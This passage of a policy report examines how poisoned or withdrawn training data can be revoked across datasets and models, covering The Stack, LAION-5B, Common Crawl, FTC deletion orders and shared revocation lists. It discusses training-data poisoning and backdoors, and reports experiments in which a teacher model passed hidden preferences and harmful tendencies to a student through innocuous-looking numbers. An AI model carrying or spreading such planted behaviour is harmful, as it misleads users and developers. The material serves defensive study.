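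Post-training is harder to divide into separate experts. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (*Train Separately, Merge Together*, 2026) trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety with a method called BAR. They found that keeping the shared layers fixed, as FlexOlmo does, made the experts significantly worse. BAR therefore lets the experts change the shared layers and averages the resulting versions. The merged model scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything.

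Replacing an expert with a better one takes little compute in BAR, but deleting an expert would probably not remove all of its influence, because training it also changed the averaged layers. This is a serious drawback for revoking annotators and other post-training contributors.

No leading AI company has publicly said that it uses any of these designs to make sources removable. Separate experts would make most sense for licensed publishers and other large suppliers, because a developer can name them before training and may also need to remove them later for legal reasons. X's comments on other people's websites would still be in the shared public text.

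## Who decides on a revocation, and how does it reach existing copies?

A developer that revokes Contributor X can clean up its own corpus and models, but not other people's copies. When hosts have withdrawn training data, copies of the data or models trained on it have often stayed in use for months or years. Revocation therefore needs someone with the authority to decide and a way to get the decision to everyone who holds a copy.

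### The Stack's rule on updating

BigCode lets programmers have their code removed from its dataset, The Stack. They can look up their repositories on a website and request the removal of some or all of them. According to BigCode's paper *The Stack*, the team verifies that the person owns the repositories before removing them. BigCode introduced this process on 15 November 2022, 19 days after it published the dataset.

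The ownership rule prevents people from removing each other's code, but it also stops some people from removing code they wrote. In the forum thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to the NixOS software project wanted to withdraw but couldn't, because the repositories belonged to the organisation. The rule wouldn't help against X, who would never ask to be removed.

Users of Hugging Face's dataset *The Stack* agree in its terms to update their existing copies to the most recent usable version. According to *The Turing Way*, an online handbook for researchers, anyone who shares a copy must also pass on the same terms. Users had downloaded the dataset 50,200 times by May 2023, and the maintainers have no obvious way to check who updated.

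In *Legal issue(s)*, the programmer arborelia complained that the rule had failed. They wrote that version 2.1 of the dataset no longer contained their code, but that Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1 and BigCode had trained StarCoder 2 on it. The rule covers copies of the dataset, so a developer could follow it and still keep a model trained on the removed code.

The rule may have weakened since. The Stack v3 still leaves out withdrawn repositories at each patch release. But Hugging Face released it under a standard licence that requires users to credit the source, and the dataset's description doesn't mention a duty to update.

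### LAION-5B: withdrawn, cleaned and reissued

LAION-5B was an index of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions, that developers used to train image generators. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to child sexual abuse images. LAION, the German non-profit that maintained the index, withdrew it on 19 December and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION still tells people to use the cleaned version.

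LAION (2024) describes how it found the links without looking at the images. Child-protection organisations in the UK and Canada supplied lists of hashes of known abuse images. LAION had already calculated hashes for its own images to protect the dataset from poisoning, so it could compare them with these lists. It removed 2,236 links, many of which were probably dead.

LAION could not publish those links, because the list would have been a directory of illegal material. Anyone with an old copy can instead compare it with the new version and delete whatever is missing from the new one. LAION also removed about 65 million other links that its filters had flagged as risky, so no one can tell from the comparison which links led to abuse images. A developer could remove poisoned documents the same way, to avoid showing attackers exactly which ones it had found.

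The method works only for people who choose to use it, and it doesn't change trained models. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an old version of the image generator Stable Diffusion stayed on Hugging Face until the day before the cleaned dataset came out. The Stanford report had linked this version to explicit images. Runway, the company that removed it, called the removal a planned retirement of old models. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

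### Has Common Crawl removed publishers' pages?

Publishers and Common Crawl disagree about what removal means. The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance made a similar request for its members a year later. In December 2024, Common Crawl's lawyer told the alliance that about 50% of the members' content had been removed.

In November 2025 *The Atlantic* reported that many of the Times's articles were still in the archive. It also found that none of the archive's content files had changed since 2016, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*.

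In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, denied misleading anyone and explained that the organisation can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the affected pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. A publisher who searches for its pages may therefore find nothing, even though anyone can still download them.

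Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reports that the Dutch anti-piracy group BREIN said Common Crawl was removing more than 2 million news articles at its request. The report doesn't specify whether Common Crawl was deleting the text or hiding it, and only someone who downloaded the archive files could tell.

Common Crawl also publishes a list of the websites that have asked to be left out, which it said would alert users who didn't know about the requests (Common Crawl, 2025). *Letter to Common Crawl* (News Media Alliance, 2026) objected that the list doesn't include an instruction to stop using the material, and said some removal requests were more than two and a half years old. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that another trade body sent a cease-and-desist letter in June, and that one entry on the list now covers more than 900 news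 sites.

Common Crawl could make the list much more effective without editing any old files. If its download software skipped listed pages by default, developers who used it would apply the removals unless they deliberately overrode the setting.

### Retracted datasets that stayed in use

Some datasets have continued to circulate after their creators withdrew them completely. Duke University researchers made DukeMTMC from surveillance video of people on campus, recorded without their consent. They took it down in June 2019 after a newspaper investigation, but *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) notes that people could still download it and datasets derived from it.

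Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied three retracted image collections: DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) summarises their findings that all three remained widely available through file-sharing sites and derived datasets, and that researchers used them in hundreds of papers published months after the retractions.

Use of a withdrawn dataset may eventually decline. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that earlier researchers found 21 GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, while a search in December 2022 found four. The two searches may have used different methods, so the real decline could be smaller.

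*Multimodal datasets* also argues that closing a dataset after criticism is often a step backwards, because it does little to fix the underlying problems. For poisoned data, a reasonable compromise is to end public distribution and keep a restricted copy for researchers trying to identify the poison or test repaired models.

### Derived data and the subliminal learning experiments

Derived datasets are harder to find than copies because they may have new names and contain only part of the original. Published model weights are also easy to copy, as with the malicious model that was still available from Ollama after its removal from Hugging Face. Developers also often use one model's output to train another. If X's documents influenced the first model, they might influence the second too, even if its developer never had any of X's text.

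In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that this influence can be invisible in the output. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and punctuation, and trained a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. They called this subliminal learning and found it mainly when both models came from the same base model. They also found that a teacher could pass on a tendency to give harmful answers.

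The effect now looks fragile, at least in models with public weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with several such models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). LoRA is a low-compute training method that adds a small set of new parameters to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters instead.

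The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. In one test, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models. Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation applies to those models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its customer training service works.

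The lists of numbers in these experiments looked harmless, so a developer can't tell whether derived data is safe just by reading it. The developer also needs to record which model produced each dataset. The experiments concerned general preferences and tendencies, and they don't show that a hidden backdoor would pass between models in the same way.

Revoking everything a poisoned model wrote would still be excessive. The developer should first test for the unwanted behaviour in models that share a base with the poisoned one and were trained on its output.

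### Who could decide?

| Who decides | Main power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | Can stop using a source the same day | Other developers may never hear about it |
| Dataset host | Can give all new users a cleaned version | Can't recall copies or trained models |
| Operator of a shared list | Can warn every subscriber at once | Can't make them act |
| Regulator | Can require a company to delete data and models | Usually needs a long investigation and a breach of the law |
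| Court | Can hear both sides and issue a binding order | Can take years |

Developers should make most revocation decisions, because they know what they trained on and can act quickly. But a developer may keep quiet about a backdoor to avoid the cost of retraining, and a regulator or court would then have to step in.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has required companies to delete models. In its first major facial recognition case, the FTC accused Everalbum, a photo-storage company, of misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos after people closed their accounts. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete any models it had developed even partly with those users' photos.

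Later settlements applied the same remedy to other companies. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built with children's data that the FTC said it had collected without proper parental consent. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete images from its facial recognition system and any models developed from them. Of these orders, Rite Aid's is the closest to a revocation that reaches existing copies, because the company also had to tell third parties to delete the images and models.

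In all three cases, the FTC accused the company itself of wrongdoing, whereas a developer whose training data X has poisoned is a victim. The remedy could also be far out of proportion to X's share of the example corpus, which is 0.01%. A rule against any model trained even partly on X's documents could force a developer to scrap a model that cost $490 million. A fairer rule would require the developer to fix the harmful behaviour or withdraw the model, and let it choose how.

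A court may dismiss a case before ruling on the data. In November 2024, according to PPC Land, a US federal court dismissed the news publisher Raw Story's lawsuit over OpenAI's training data because the publisher lacked standing, the legal right to sue. The ruling suggests that a publisher may have to show that a developer's use of its articles caused it specific harm.

**Disclosure rules.** A regulator or list operator also needs to know who used the revoked data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using an official template. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires a high-level description of the datasets used to train generative AI systems. Neither law requires a list of documents or contributors, so the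 summaries can show that a developer used Common Crawl but not whether it used one of X's comments.

The summaries can still show which parties a revocation has to reach. According to the one AIAL (2025) published for Hugging Face's small language model SmolLM3, the model used only public datasets, and the original curators processed the data and handled opt-outs in different ways. A removal from Common Crawl would have to reach those curators first, then Hugging Face, and then anyone who had built on SmolLM3.

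### The case for a shared list

The most obvious advantage is speed, since a developer that finds poisoned data could warn every other developer the same day, before they train on the same source.

Shared evidence is also more complete. If X splits its work over 250 accounts, one developer's 100 random checks will catch only two or three of them. If ten developers each make their own 100 random checks and pool the results, they will catch about 24, provided they recognise every poisoned document they read.

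LAION's experience supports this. It received 16.2 million hashes that the child-protection organisations had collected over many years, and it could not have produced them itself. But a known abuse image has a fixed hash, whereas an attacker can change a poisoned document's hash by rewording it each time. A shared list for training data would therefore need to include accounts, domains and descriptions of the attack as well as hashes.

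### The case against one central list

If each developer decides alone, one may remove a wrongly accused website from its corpus while others keep it. A central list would remove the website from all of their corpora. It would also make honest sources easier to frame, because an attacker would have to fool only one organisation.

Existing data filters show how a shared rule can have unintended effects. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) tested seven filters on samples of English web pages from Common Crawl. It counted mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and how many of those mentions each filter removed. The paper uses "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for certain ethnic minorities in Western countries.

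| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to web pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The first two filters, which look for harmful language, removed a larger share of the mentions of women, while the last two, which look for quality, removed a larger share of the mentions of men. The study counted the people mentioned in the text, not its authors, so it is only indirect evidence about lists of contributors. But it shows that a filter's effect on different groups depends heavily on its design. If all developers used the same filter or list, their models would have the same gaps.

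Governments could also press a central operator to exclude their critics. China's standard for generative AI puts inciting subversion of the state in the same broad category of prohibited content as more ordinary offences, so a list based on it could exclude political opponents. Propaganda is difficult even for a well-meaning operator, because deciding that a news site is propaganda is partly a political judgement, whereas identifying an account that planted a trigger phrase is mostly a technical one. A security list should cover only deliberate attempts to manipulate models and leave judgements about opinions to each developer.

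The list would also be an attractive target, because someone who broke into it could remove their own entry or exclude thousands of honest sources at once. To guard against this, the operator could require several organisations to sign each change, and could publish every change in a log that nobody can alter without being detected.

These risks are much smaller if the list provides evidence and each developer decides what to do with it. An entry could include the poisoned document, the reason for attributing it to a certain account, the date of collection and the name of whoever reported it. Without that name, ten developers who all relied on the same report could seem to have confirmed it independently.

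### How much proof is enough?

Malicious contributors are probably rare, so even an accurate test can flag mostly honest people. Suppose 1,000 of a million contributors are malicious, and a test flags 90% of them and 1% of honest contributors. It would flag 900 malicious contributors and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8% of the people it flagged would be malicious.

If a second, independent test with the same accuracy also had to flag them, 810 malicious and about 100 honest contributors would remain, so 89% of those flagged twice would be malicious. That is enough evidence to pause the use of their data, but not to accuse them publicly, because one in nine would be innocent. Two automatic detectors trained on the same examples may make the same mistakes, so a person should preferably do the second check by examining the document and the account records.

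A lower standard of evidence is reasonable when little is at stake for the source. Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links that might expose private information about children. LAION could confirm only some of them but removed every match, since losing a few hundred links hardly affected a dataset of billions. A shared list that affects someone's entire work should require stronger evidence, and its operator should have an independent reviewer confirm that evidence before naming anyone.

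### Notice, appeal and reinstatement

LAION learned about the Stanford report from journalists one day before publication. It complained that earlier notice would have let it remove the links sooner. Early private notice is even more important for a backdoor, because publishing the trigger would let other people use it. Whoever finds the poison should tell the dataset host and the affected developers first, and set a deadline for making the problem public so that nobody can hide it indefinitely.

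The developer should notify the accused contributor soon after pausing the use of their data and saving the evidence. An attacker who was notified earlier could delete the original pages. The notice should go to the account holder and also to the website's owner, who may know that someone stole the account or have records that identify the real author.

Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal. A shared list also needs a way to mark an entry as disputed, because a developer that sees only "revoked" can't tell that the case is still open. Contributors who can't be reached when they are accused should be able to appeal later.

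A successful appeal has to reach every copy of the list, just as the revocation did. Each update should include restored sources as well as new revocations, and developers should fetch updates before every training run. They should also keep disputed documents in separate storage until the appeal ends, unless the material is illegal to possess. If they delete the documents and the original website disappears, it may be impossible to restore the documents even if the contributor wins the appeal.

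Some revoked sources should be reconsidered even if nobody appeals. A domain may have a new owner, or a website may have closed the comment section that X used. The operator could review such sources once a year and return them to unchecked status. Developers would then treat them as new and sample their documents before using them.
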